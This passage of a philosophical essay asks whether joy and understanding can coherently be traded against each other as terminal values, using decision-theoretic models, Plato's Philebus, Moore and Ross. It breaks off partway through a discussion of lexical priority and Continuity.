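# Whether joy and understanding can coherently be traded against each other as ultimate values

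## What trading joy against understanding would mean

People often want both joy and understanding for their own sake, and sometimes they can get more of one only by accepting less of the other. Philosophers disagree about what such a trade involves. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake, so understanding matters only as far as it brings pleasure or prevents pain. Pluralists hold that several things are good for their own sake, and many of them include understanding or knowledge. These pluralists need to explain how much joy would make up for a given loss of understanding, and whether someone can answer that question without contradicting themselves.

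Suppose a person must choose between two futures that differ only in joy and understanding. Future A has 10 units of joy and 2 of understanding, while Future B has 4 units of joy and 6 of understanding. The units are illustrative, since nobody has an instrument that measures either quantity.

### The terms

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants only for what it brings about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man wants to give her penicillin and wants to save her life, and English has the same verb for both. But if he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. His wish to save her life does not depend on a further result in that way.

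The same test applies to reasons for wanting to understand. If a pharmacology student would lose all interest in her subject once a machine could cure the sick without her help, she values understanding it only instrumentally. If she would keep some interest, she also values it terminally. A value can be both instrumental and terminal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of health, which people want for what it lets them do and also just because it is good to be healthy.

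"Joy" here means experiential well-being in general, which covers any experience that feels good to the one who has it, including quiet contentment.

Accuracy is how well a mind's beliefs match the world. Beliefs are often compared to a map and the world to its territory. The image goes back to Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American writer on language, who wrote in *Science and Sanity* (1933) that a map is not the territory it represents.

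Understanding takes more than true beliefs about scattered facts. Someone who learned whether the number of blades of grass in a yard is prime would gain a true belief but understand nothing new. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who understands a subject, as a trained mechanic understands cars, has many beliefs about it that fit together, explain why things happen, and are mostly correct. Because they must be mostly correct, an astronomer who puts the earth at the centre of the universe misunderstands the sunrise, even if he has a coherent explanation for it that satisfies him completely.

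Contact with reality, which means living and acting in the actual world rather than in a simulation or a deception, is also distinct from understanding. A prisoner in a simulation who knew exactly how it worked might understand a great deal without having any such contact. A farmer who never asks why rain falls has plenty of contact with reality but little understanding of the weather.

### A terminal value need not win

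People who value understanding for its own sake are not thereby committed to choosing B. In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable* (2017), Chase Wrenn rejects the argument that, because believing the truth is not always better, truth is not good in itself. The argument relies on cases like a dying man whose last days might be more pleasant if he does not know they are his last, or a passenger who might be better off with a false belief about the departure time of a plane that will crash.

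Wrenn replies that this confuses intrinsic value with overriding value. Truth can add to the worth of every true belief even if peace of mind or survival counts for more. He also argues that truth in fact adds next to nothing, but that is a separate claim. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the sister. Her brother would withhold the penicillin, in tears, if her recovery meant that a black hole would swallow the earth, but it does not follow that he wanted her alive only as a means to something else.

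A value can fail to decide a choice because something else outweighs it or because it is no longer there, and only the first case involves a trade. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man goes to hospital with a dislocated shoulder, the doctors fix it, and he catches meningitis in the waiting room and suffers brain damage. The mended shoulder is still a good thing, but the brain damage outweighs it. By contrast, if a woman somehow became immune to every illness that doctors can diagnose, her annual check-ups would have no medical value left to outweigh. Choosing A over B is like the shoulder case, because the understanding in B was worth having and the chooser gave it up for something that seemed worth more.

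### Four conditions of coherence

Decision theorists study how a person's preferences and beliefs ought to fit together. The standard theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, asks four things of preferences. The formal versions are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015); in plain words they come to this:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
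- Transitivity: if she ranks Y at least as high as X, and Z at least as high as Y, then she ranks Z at least as high as X.
- Independence: if she ranks Y at least as high as X, she keeps to that order when the same third outcome has the same chance of taking the place of either.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

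Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person meets all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. These numbers are her utilities. We can find them by assigning 0 to the worst future on offer and 1 to the best, then asking her for the lowest chance of the best future, with the worst otherwise, that she would accept in exchange for future B. If she answers three quarters, B has a utility of 0.75.

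None of the four conditions mentions joy or understanding. A person who cares only about joy can satisfy them, and so can a person who would give up a great deal of joy for a little understanding. The conditions restrict how preferences fit together, and someone who violates them can, for instance, end up accepting a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. So whether a mind can coherently trade one terminal value for another depends on how its preferences about such trades fit together.

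### Four ways to rank the two futures

The simplest way to trade joy against understanding is at a fixed exchange rate, with one unit of understanding worth k units of joy. Future A is then worth 10 + 2k and future B is worth 4 + 6k, so B is better if k is above 1.5, A is better if k is below 1.5, and the person is indifferent if k is exactly 1.5. This arrangement meets all four conditions, provided that she ranks gambles by their average score. Many people will find it hard to accept, however, that at k = 2 a future with no joy and 8 units of understanding is exactly as good as B, since both are worth 16.

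Under lexical priority, joy and understanding have no exchange rate. A person who gives understanding priority ranks futures by understanding and uses joy only to break ties, so she picks B, and she would still pick B if A held a million units of joy. If she gives joy priority instead, she picks A however much understanding B holds. James Griffin calls this relation "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. A terminal value is also an overriding one only when it has lexical priority. Such a ranking can be complete and transitive, but it violates Continuity, as W. D. Ross's ranking of knowledge above pleasure will show.

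Perhaps, though, joy is worth more to someone who understands her life, and understanding is worth more to someone who enjoys it. A crude way to model this is to multiply joy by understanding. A then scores 10 × 2 = 20 and B scores 4 × 6 = 24, so B ranks higher. A future with none of one value scores nothing, however much it has of the other. The two values still have an exchange rate, but it depends on how much of each a person already has. In A, someone who lost one of her two units of understanding would need 10 more units of joy to get back to 20. In B, someone who lost one of her six units would need only 0.8 more units of joy to get back to 24. This model is related to G. E. Moore's idea of organic unities, wholes that can be worth more or less than the values of their parts added together.

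Independence allows this sort of interaction, because it applies to outcomes that exclude one another, not to the ingredients of a single outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides between a future with 10 units of joy and no understanding and a future with 10 units of understanding and no joy. On the product model the gamble scores 0, because the joy a person would have had if the coin had landed the other way does nothing for the understanding she actually gets. A certain future with 5 units of each scores 25.

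Finally, she may have no exact rate. She is sure that a unit of understanding is worth at least 1 unit of joy and at most 3, but her values don't determine a rate within that range. Philosophers often represent values like these with a set of utility functions, here one for each admissible k. At k = 1, A leads by 12 to 10; at k = 3, B leads by 22 to 16. She therefore ranks neither future above the other, but she doesn't consider them equal either. She can still rule out some futures. One with 5 units of joy and 3 of understanding is worse than A at every rate from 1 to 3, even though it contains more understanding.

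This last person violates Completeness. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, everyone's preferences are complete, since everyone eventually chooses something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment about which option is better, and many of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, deny that rationality requires a judgment on every pair of options. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the person be able to fill the gaps without violating the other conditions. She can do that here by settling on any single k in the range.

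### What the units hide

These sums took the units for granted, and the verdicts depend on them in different ways. If we halve the unit of joy, A holds 20 and B holds 8, and the threshold for k rises from 1.5 to 3, though neither future has changed. An exchange rate therefore means nothing unless we state the units. The product model still ranks B above A after this change (the scores become 48 and 40), but its ranking can depend on where the scale starts. If 3 of the original units of joy in each future were a neutral state wrongly counted as pleasant, A would score 7 × 2 = 14 and B only 1 × 6 = 6, which would reverse the ranking. With a fixed exchange rate, the same correction leaves the ranking unchanged because it lowers both totals by 3.

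It is harder to establish whether joy and understanding have real units. Elinor Mason points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) that "pleasure" may name several things, such as intellectual and sensual experiences, in which case there may be no single quantity to measure. Accuracy looks easier to measure, since philosophers have devised formal rules that score a whole body of beliefs. But those scores may not measure understanding, because philosophers disagree about how much accuracy it requires. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that genuine understanding requires mostly correct beliefs about the subject. Catherine Elgin replies that scientists understand phenomena better by using idealised models that they know to be strictly false. If she is right, a score that penalised every falsehood would sometimes fall as understanding improved.

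### Does weighing need a common currency?

If the following argument worked, nobody would have two terminal values to trade. To weigh joy against understanding, a person has to put both on a single scale, and whatever that scale measures is what she ultimately wants. If it measures joy, she values understanding only as a source of joy, and if it measures understanding, she values joy only as an aid to understanding. If it measures some third thing, she values both only as means to that thing. So at most one of a person's values is terminal, and she cannot make such a trade and remain a pluralist.

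The fixed-rate sum doesn't support this, even though it converted understanding into joy, because joy can be converted into understanding just as well. At k = 2, A comes to 7 units of understanding and B to 8, instead of 14 and 16 units of joy, and B still ranks higher. A rate of exchange measures how much of one thing a person would give up for another, not whether she wants either for the sake of the other.

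The version with a third currency draws much of its appeal from an ambiguity in the word "utility". Jeremy Bentham used it for a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness (quoted in John Broome, *Utility*, 1991). Economists now also use it, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, for the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. Someone who maximises utility in a sense like Bentham's pursues one good, whereas someone who maximises it in the economists' sense pursues whatever she prefers, and the number represents the order of her preferences.

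Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are utilities in the economists' sense, numbers derived from a person's preferences. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for three futures represent those preferences just as well as 1, 4 and 5 would, and it would be strange if the quantity of an ultimate good were open to choice in this way. Nor does being able to assign numbers show that a person would trade joy against understanding. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of futures can be represented by numbers, including the ranking of someone who gives understanding lexical priority and would not give up any of it for any amount of joy.

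Yudkowsky describes a related mistake by a philosopher who thinks that everyone is selfish. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it for the importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker assigns utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to actions. The mother acts to bring about an outcome in which her son lives. The expected utility of her action explains why she acts, but it is not what she is trying to get. By the same reasoning, a mind with two terminal values has two terms in its utility function, and utility is not a third thing it wants.

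I think this reply succeeds against the argument as stated, but it leaves a fair question open.

A utility function can record that a person trades at k = 2 without explaining why the rate is 2 and not 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism, Michael Stocker discusses almost the same choice, between lying on a beach for pleasure and discussing philosophy for understanding. He says people settle it by asking which would make for a day better spent, and often they can tell easily. Griffin similarly ranks goods by their worth to a person's life, on what he calls a super-scale with no super-value behind it. Mason finds it hard to see what worth to one's life could be if it is not a super-value, and the phrase does sound like the name of a good. Stocker has the better answer. On his view, joy and understanding are parts of a day well spent, not means to it as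 penicillin is a means to recovery, so a person can want each for its own sake and still care how they add up.

Regret gives pluralists some further support, though less than they hope. Someone who swaps a ten-pound note for a twenty loses nothing, but someone who chooses B gives up 6 units of joy for extra understanding, which is not joy even if it is worth more. Stocker and Bernard Williams both think regret is reasonable in such cases and take this as a sign that values are plural. Thomas Hurka objects that someone who believes in a single value can regret the loss too. If the better option provides that value through knowledge and the worse one through pleasure, choosing the better one still means losing the pleasure.

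Hedonists do better to argue from simplicity. They can say that a single value explains why everything else on the pluralist's list is worth having, while a list alone explains nothing. Patricia Marino replies that if there really are several values, the true explanation is the one that mentions several. The common-currency argument doesn't help hedonists, because they make trades too. As Griffin notes, people weigh different dimensions of pleasure against each other. If every such weighing needed a currency more basic than the things being weighed, pleasure would not be basic either.

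## Plato's choice between pleasure and intelligence

Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) contains an early argument for wanting both joy and understanding. The dialogue is about whether pleasure or wisdom is the good, meaning what makes a life worth choosing. Philebus thinks it is pleasure, and Protarchus defends this view on his behalf. Socrates has argued for wisdom, but he then recalls hearing, perhaps in a dream, that the good is neither of the two but a third thing better than both.

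### The two pure lives

Socrates and Protarchus first agree that the good is perfect, that every intelligent being pursues it, and that it is sufficient, so whoever has it needs nothing else. Socrates then proposes to consider a life of pleasure without any wisdom and a life of wisdom without any pleasure. If Protarchus would want anything added to either life, that life does not contain the good.

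Protarchus says that he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and that with enjoyment he would have everything. Socrates then removes mind, memory, knowledge and true opinion from that life. Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself or remember ever having done so. Without true opinion, he could not think that he was enjoying himself while he was, and without the power to calculate, he could not expect any pleasure in the future. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster, and Protarchus admits that the argument has left him speechless.

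The life of intelligence has wisdom, knowledge and a perfect memory of all things, but no pleasure or pain, great or small. Here Socrates only asks whether anyone would be willing to live that way, without listing what they would lose. Protarchus answers that neither this life nor the life of pleasure could ever seem desirable to him or, he thinks, to anyone else. He says everyone would prefer a life that combines the two.

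Socrates' only argument against the second life, of intelligence without pleasure, is that people would refuse it. He rules out counterexamples by adding that anyone who chose differently would be acting from ignorance or some unfortunate necessity. Yet he and Protarchus do not hold to this verdict throughout. Sommerville (2019) points out in *Attitudinal Pleasure in Plato’s Philebus* that both also accept that a pleasureless life of pure thought is the most godlike. Perhaps the verdict applies only to creatures like us, since when Philebus objects that Socrates' mind fails the test too, Socrates grants this of his own mind but not of the divine one.

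### The order of goods

Later in the dialogue, Socrates compares the speakers to wine-pourers with a fountain of honey, which is pleasure, and a fountain of plain water, which is wisdom. They do not pour in everything. They start with the truest pleasures and the truest kinds of knowledge, and Socrates warns that a mixture without measure and proportion is only a jumble that ruins its own ingredients. Plato ends with a ranking of goods:

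1. measure, moderation and fitness
2. proportion, beauty, perfection and sufficiency
3. mind and wisdom
4. sciences, arts and true opinions
5. pure, painless pleasures, which accompany knowledge and sometimes perception

*The Place of Flawed Pleasures in a Good Life*, an article in the *Plato Journal*, takes the dialogue's main thesis to be that every form of cognition contributes to the human good, and that certain pleasures also contribute but rank lower.

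Socrates also says that mind is "ten thousand times more akin" than pleasure to the winner of the contest. He is comparing how closely each resembles the beauty, proportion and truth that make the mixture good, not giving a rate at which anyone should exchange pleasure for wisdom. Since he ranks measure first, he seems to think that the proportions matter more than the amount of either ingredient.

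### What the comparison proves

Near the end of Plato's dialogue, Socrates repeats the test more exactly. He asks whether anyone would prefer wisdom with no pleasure to wisdom with some pleasure, or every pleasure with no wisdom to every pleasure with some wisdom. In each pair, one life has everything the other has and something more.

Anyone who adds up joy and understanding will pick the fuller life, whatever positive exchange rate they use between the two. Someone who gives understanding lexical priority will also pick it, because joy breaks the tie in the first pair and understanding decides the second. So will someone with no exact rate, because the fuller life wins at every rate they could accept. A hedonist should be indifferent in the second pair, provided that the added wisdom brings no added pleasure. The argument therefore bears on whether there is only one good. It does not help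 anyone choose between Future A and Future B, since each has more of one good and less of the other.

Protarchus does make a stronger claim, that neither pure life is desirable at all. If joy and understanding simply added up, a life of the greatest pleasures should be very desirable even without wisdom, so if he is right, they do not. But his only argument for this is his own reaction to two lives that no human has ever led.

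### The hedonist's way out

A hedonist can accept everything Socrates says about the oyster and still deny that wisdom is good in itself. People enjoy remembering a holiday and looking forward to the next one. A creature with no memory or foresight misses those pleasures, so its life is worse than the mixed life even when judged only by pleasure.

Socrates did stipulate that the first life would contain the greatest pleasures from beginning to end, which leaves no room for memory to add more. But a life without cognition may not be able to contain the greatest pleasures. O'Reilly, in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, reads the passage as a reductio, in which Plato refutes the hypothesis that a life could be most pleasant without cognition by showing that it leads to an absurdity. (Fowler's translation calls the jellyfish a mollusc.) If this is what Plato refuted, his argument does little to undermine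 hedonism, because hedonists can agree that the most pleasant life needs a mind and value the mind for the pleasure it makes possible.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought the passage was a stronger objection to hedonism. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he quotes it at length and concludes that we value the consciousness of pleasure, not pleasure by itself. He argues that anyone who thinks pleasure alone is good must be ready to aim at the greatest happiness even if they would never know about it. Even if pleasure and consciousness always occurred together, a hedonist would still have to call consciousness a mere means.

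Moore then concedes that hedonists have mostly meant conscious pleasure, and that the correction has little practical importance. He is right, because joy is a kind of experience and so cannot go unfelt. Much of what Socrates takes away is the belief that one is enjoying oneself, which is distinct from the joy itself. A baby laughing at a spoon presumably enjoys it without having that belief.

A fairer test would keep the felt joy the same and add only memory and knowledge. Many people would still want the memory and knowledge. In *Value Theory*, Hurka traces this objection to mindless pleasure through fiction, from the lotus-eaters of the *Odyssey* to *Brave New World*. Hedonists can answer that it is hard to imagine a life with memories without also imagining the pleasure of having them, so an apparent preference for knowledge may be a preference for more joy. That is a good reason to trust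 the intuition less, and an equally good reason to doubt the verdict on the life of intelligence. Readers who recoil from that life may be imagining boredom, which is a kind of pain, and Socrates has ruled out pain.

### Moore's organic unities

Moore's method was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask what it would then be worth. He called this the only safe way to find out how much value a thing has in itself. Socrates does much the same with his two lives. But Moore also held a principle that limits what we can learn about a mixture by considering its ingredients in isolation.

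In the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he states that the value of an organic unity need not even be proportional to the sum of the values of its parts. His example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value or none. Awareness as such can't be worth much either, because being aware of some dull things is worth next to nothing, even though there is nothing positively bad about those things. Yet awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. The extra value belongs to the combination, so we would not find it by examining the parts separately.

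Moore later applies the principle to knowledge. He thinks the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth very little to someone who was unaware of the notes or of how they fit together. A listener who takes in all the notes but feels nothing also misses most of what makes the experience good. He concludes that knowledge has little or no value by itself but is an essential part of the highest goods. Yudkowsky similarly thinks scientific discovery needs both a finding and joy in the finding.

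If Moore is right, Protarchus could reject both pure lives and still be wrong to infer that either ingredient adds little to a life that has both. We could also describe the same facts by saying that joy itself becomes more valuable when combined with understanding. Hurka notes that a strict definition of intrinsic value rules out this description, because it lets a thing's value depend only on its internal properties, while a looser definition allows it. He says that we can make the same claims with either definition. Trades between joy and understanding depend only on the total value, so they are the same under both definitions.

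### Adding and multiplying

Joy and understanding are complementary if each is worth more when the other is present, as in the product model. The table compares that model with one-to-one addition for five lives, each containing 12 units of joy and understanding combined. The last column applies to the product model.

| Joy | Understanding | Sum | Product | Joy needed to replace one unit of understanding |
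|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | no unit to lose |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 27 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If a life's value is the sum of its joy and understanding, all five lives are equally good, and one unit of joy always replaces one unit of understanding. If its value is the product of the two, a life with only joy or only understanding is worthless, as Protarchus thought, and replacing one unit of understanding takes twelve times as much joy in the second life as in the fourth.

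Multiplying joy by understanding is too crude in at least two ways. It gives either pure life a score of 0, whereas Moore allows that a part may have a little value on its own. Adding the sum to the product would fix this, giving 12 for either pure life and 48 for the even mixture. Pain is a bigger problem, because if a man's joy is minus 5, each further unit of understanding lowers his product by 5, which implies that he would do better to understand less. Hurka mentions that Freud, at the end of his life, refused painkillers to keep his mind clear for thinking, so Freud evidently did not think that pain had made his understanding a burden.

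### Can more joy make a life worse?

Under these formulas, extra joy never harms someone who has some understanding. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who studies how values compare, thinks it can. *Dimensions of Value*, by Hedden and Muñoz, quotes her as saying that of two lives that differ only in pleasure, the more pleasant may be no better, because "too much pleasure may make for an unbalanced life". Another of her examples is a 90-second roller coaster ride that becomes less pleasurable overall when the designers double its most intense four seconds.

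If Chang is right, then the Strong Pareto principle is false. According to this principle, one option is better overall than another if it is better in some dimension of value and at least as good in all the others. Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle with an example in which one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning.

The first is to count balance as a third dimension, worth, say, minus twice the gap between the other two. The second life then scores 100, 50 and minus 100. If we add the scores, it gets 50 and the first life gets 100. We can therefore rank the second life worse overall without violating Strong Pareto, because it is worse in balance. Someone might object that making a life less pleasant can't improve it in any respect, but Chang can't, since she thinks the less pleasant life may be better overall.

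Second, they deny that the unbalanced life is worse. Balance can matter, they say, simply because each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. If we add the square roots of the scores, a life with 49 of each good gets 14, while a life with 100 of one and 0 of the other gets 10. More of either good is still always an improvement. On this formula the two goods are not complementary, since what a unit of meaning adds depends only on how much meaning the life already has. So preferring the balanced life does not show that two goods are complementary. We would also need to know whether a gain in understanding is worth more to someone who can enjoy it. On that question, Moore's listener who feels nothing is better evidence than Protarchus's choice.

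The first reply saves the principle but concedes Chang's point about trading. Suppose the two scores were for joy and understanding, and someone with 100 units of joy and 50 of understanding lost a unit of understanding. More joy would only add to the imbalance, and we would have to take away 3 units of joy to restore her old total, which is hard to believe. We usually picture too much pleasure as taking time from friends or work, but in Chang's example everything else stays the same, which makes the second reply more plausible.

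### Trading within the mixture

People can therefore trade complementary goods at a rate that changes with the mixture. Moore accepts such trades. He thinks a true belief that what we admire is real can make up for a good deal of beauty and feeling, so loving a real landscape may be worth as much as loving a far more beautiful imaginary one.

A person's preferences can be consistent even if the rate at which she would trade joy for understanding changes. Suppose a woman has 9 units of joy and 3 of understanding, and ranks lives by the product of the two, which is a complete and transitive ranking. Her own life scores 27. She would give up a unit of understanding for 5 of joy, because 14 times 2 is 28. She would then give up at most about 4.67 units of joy to get the unit of understanding back, so no series of trades she accepts can return her to where she started or leave her somewhere worse.

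Joy and understanding can't be traded against each other if they are as strictly complementary as left and right shoes, so that the smaller quantity alone sets the value of a life. If someone with 6 units of each lost a unit of understanding, the value of her life would drop from 6 to 5, and no amount of extra joy would restore it. This seems too strict, since people with a modest understanding of the world are surely better off for being happier.

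Looser forms of complementarity put no limit on how much value joy can add to a life. J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge contemporary of Moore's, argued that a life with as little consciousness as an oyster's and a slight surplus of pleasure would be worth more than any human life if it lasted long enough. Multiplying joy by understanding does not block this conclusion, because an oyster with a hundredth of a unit of understanding and 10,000 units of accumulated joy scores 100, well above the 36 of the best life in the table. Kraut (2024) replies that enough of the distinctively human goods is better than any amount of the lower goods an oyster can have, and he thinks Plato and Aristotle would be comfortable with this. But Socrates asked Protarchus only about a single lifetime as an oyster, not about a million years as one. Kraut's reply requires a form of lexical priority, which complementarity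 alone doesn't provide.

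## Ross's ranking of knowledge above pleasure

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Mill thought that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question, whereas Socrates knows both.

Mill proposed to settle such comparisons by asking people who know both pleasures well. Under his rule, which Lee quotes in *Mill's Test for Qualitative Superiority*, one pleasure is superior in quality if these judges prefer it even when it brings a great deal of discontent, and would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of".

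The last few words make this weaker than lexical priority. Suppose a human life has room for at most 100 units of joy, and a judge thinks a unit of understanding is worth 150 units of joy. She will never give up a unit of understanding for joy, so she passes Mill's test, yet she has an ordinary exchange rate between the two. A being with the same values and room for 200 units of joy would give up a unit of understanding to get them. Mill was also a hedonist, and his judges compare only pleasures. If Socrates understood everything and enjoyed none of it, the test would not count his understanding in his favour.

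The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) said that virtue is a higher good that no amount of pleasure could match. His view of knowledge is more complicated.

### The ranking of 1930

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross lists four things that are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice (happiness in proportion to merit). To show that knowledge belongs on the list, he imagines two universes with equal virtue, pleasure, and justice, but people in one understand the laws of nature far better than people in the other. He thinks nobody can doubt that the universe with more understanding is better. Like Socrates' last test, the comparison holds everything else equal, so it doesn't show how much pleasure a given gain in knowledge is worth.

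Ross's "knowledge" also differs slightly from understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he required certainty for knowledge and ranked correct opinion below it. But he valued knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts, and valued it more the more it could explain, which brings his ideal close to understanding.

Ross ranked virtue first, knowledge second and pleasure last. *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* (Skelton, 2024) quotes the central passages from the sixth chapter of *The Right and the Good*. Ross says there that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue", and that virtue begins at a higher point on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches. He says less about knowledge, only that pleasure is "definitely inferior in value to virtue and knowledge".

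Two pages later he qualifies even this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross* explains that he thought knowledge was better than pleasure only if it at least partly fulfilled a desire for knowledge, because that desire is virtuous. He did not think it was better as a mere condition of the intellect. A chemist who had long wanted to know the boiling point of mercury would therefore gain something better than pleasure by learning it, but a man who happened to overhear it while waiting for a bus would not.

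This is hard to reconcile with the flat statement that pleasure is inferior to knowledge, unless Ross meant the later passage to make the earlier one precise. On that reading, knowledge outranks pleasure because of the virtue in wanting it. Skelton infers that knowledge of this kind has the same standing as virtue and therefore also always outranks pleasure, though Ross never says so explicitly in 1930. Either way, the book offers little support for the view that understanding as such should come before joy.

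### The change of 1939

Ross revised the scheme in *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939), in the chapter *The Nature of Goodness*, by replacing knowledge with the mental activity that leads to it. He says that this activity is good in proportion to how closely it follows the principles of logic. A student who copies an answer from the back of the book gains the knowledge with hardly any of this activity.

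Ross now puts intellectual activity beside virtue and artistic creation, as something admirable. We admire people for a brave act or a fine proof, but nobody is admirable just for feeling pleasure. He concludes that pleasure, if good at all, must be good in some other sense. He suggests that another person's innocent pleasure is good in the sense that it is right for us to take satisfaction in it.

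Ross also withdraws the claim that virtue and pleasure lie on one scale. If they did, he argues, enough pleasure, spread over enough people or time, would counterbalance a small amount of virtue, which he can't believe. Since he now calls virtue and intellectual activity good in the same sense, the argument applies to intellectual activity too. This is the closest he comes to saying that no amount of pleasure can outweigh intellectual activity.

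But putting two goods on different scales does not rank them. Length and weight have no common scale, and it doesn't follow that any length is greater than every weight. Skelton quotes David Phillips, who asks why goodness in one sense should override goodness in another when we are deciding what to aim at. Ross says only that we are "still free to believe" that producing admirable things always takes precedence over producing pleasure for others, and that belief needs a separate argument.

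The new theory has an odd consequence for someone choosing between Future A and Future B for herself. According to Ross, a person's own pleasure is not good from her own point of view in either sense. She should therefore ignore the joy in both futures and choose B, which has more understanding. A friend choosing on her behalf would have to count the joy. In the following chapter, *Moral Goodness*, also in the Gifford Archives, Ross grants that a skilled workman usually wants both to do his job well and to have the pleasure of doing so, but under his theory the workman can treat only the good work as a good.

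This is hard to accept, especially for pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who has just learned she has terminal cancer seems right to be dismayed at the pain ahead. It also cites C. D. Broad's observation that we condemn people for recklessly discounting their own future pleasures and pains. If those pains were not bad from the person's own point of view, it would be difficult to say what was reckless about discounting them.

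### Ross's arguments

In an argument that directly concerns knowledge, Ross imagines a life of cruelty, lightly adopted opinions and enjoyment of the ugly. He argues that hedonists would have to call it the best life if it contained the most pleasure. Hedonists can reply that such a life would not be the most pleasant in our world, but Ross answers that this is only a consequence of the laws of nature, which might have been different. His answer is fair, but because the imagined life combines cruelty with careless belief, we cannot tell how much of our distaste is for the careless belief. We would find a kind and very joyful person with silly opinions much less repellent.

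His other two arguments are about virtue. The first is that we habitually feel a duty to become morally better but rarely, if ever, feel a duty to get pleasure for ourselves, which he takes to show that virtue is infinitely superior. Skelton points out that Ross had argued earlier in the same book that we do have a duty to promote our own pleasure, because it is an objective good. And even if we had no such duty, it would not follow that pleasure could never outweigh virtue.

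Ross then considers pleasure taken in cruelty. If pleasure and virtue could be measured against each other, an intense enough cruel pleasure could be good on the whole, which he thinks is impossible. Skelton replies that some slightly vicious pleasures do seem good on the whole, such as a laugh at someone's minor misfortune. For serious cruelty, he borrows Thomas Hurka's suggestion that each further unit of intensity may add less value than the one before, until extra intensity adds nothing. A torturer's enjoyment could then never be good enough to make up for what he is doing.

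Ross also expected the complaint that his ranking would make the best life an ascetic one. He replied that virtue and knowledge are among the surest sources of happiness, and that people pursue them more effectively if they sometimes stop to enjoy themselves. Skelton notes that the first reply depends on the laws of nature, which Ross would not let the hedonists rely on. The second makes enjoyment a means to something else, but few people think that children should play only because it will make them better scholars.

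### Preventing great pain

Skelton's most serious objection is about pain. Suppose you are reasonably virtuous and have a serious illness coming on, and someone else has more medicine than he needs. You could persuade him to give up the surplus by lying, but this would make your character very slightly worse. Skelton thinks it plausible that you should prevent the suffering. In another case, a philanthropist could befriend very rich people and persuade them to give large sums to effective charities, but their company would make his character slightly worse. If virtue has lexical priority, he should stay away from them, however much suffering the money would prevent.

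The objection is at least as strong against lexical priority for understanding. A historian might have to choose between finishing her work on the causes of a war and driving a stranger in agony to hospital. Ross could say that she should drive, because helping from a wish to relieve pain would be virtuous. But he insists, in the text that the Gifford Archives reproduce, that we relieve other people's pain for their sake and not to improve ourselves. If the stranger's agony is the reason to drive, then relieving it must be able to outweigh understanding the causes of the war.

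Skelton also finds an awkward result in Ross's 1939 theory. Ross allows intellectual activity to outweigh virtue, so a scientist may continue her research on fruit fly courtship even if killing so many flies somewhat coarsens her character. But she may not accept the same coarsening to prevent human suffering, however great.

A defender might limit the priority to gains in joy and make an exception for pain. Moore thought pain was a far worse evil than pleasure was a good, and Skelton suggests that someone who agrees with Moore could hold that virtue always outweighs pleasure but does not always outweigh pain. But it is hard to limit this exception to pain. Suppose a woman would give up a unit of understanding to escape a month of severe pain, and would endure that month for 1,000 units of joy. If the worth of each does not depend on the others, she must also prefer 1,000 units of joy to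 a unit of understanding. To keep the priority, she has to say that no amount of joy would make up for the month of pain. That may be true of torture, but it is less plausible for pains that people willingly endure for something they enjoy.

Skelton concludes that Ross should treat values as he treats duties. Ross thinks we should usually keep a promise to meet a friend but should break it to save the victims of an accident, so neither duty always outweighs the other. If values worked the same way, either knowledge or pleasure could outweigh the other, depending on the case.

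### Is lexical priority coherent?

An implausible ranking can still be consistent. Whether knowledge and pleasure can coherently be traded against each other depends on how strong the priority of knowledge is. Besides trumping, which is full lexical priority, Griffin described a weaker relation he called discontinuity, in which enough of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower one, but a smaller amount may not.

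Suppose understanding trumps joy for a woman, so she ranks gambles by their average understanding and uses average joy only to break ties. Her preferences are complete, because she can compare any two gambles, and they are transitive for the same reason that the order of words in a dictionary is. She also satisfies Independence, because giving the same third outcome the same chance in two gambles adds the same amount to both averages and doesn't change their order.

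She violates Continuity. Consider three futures:

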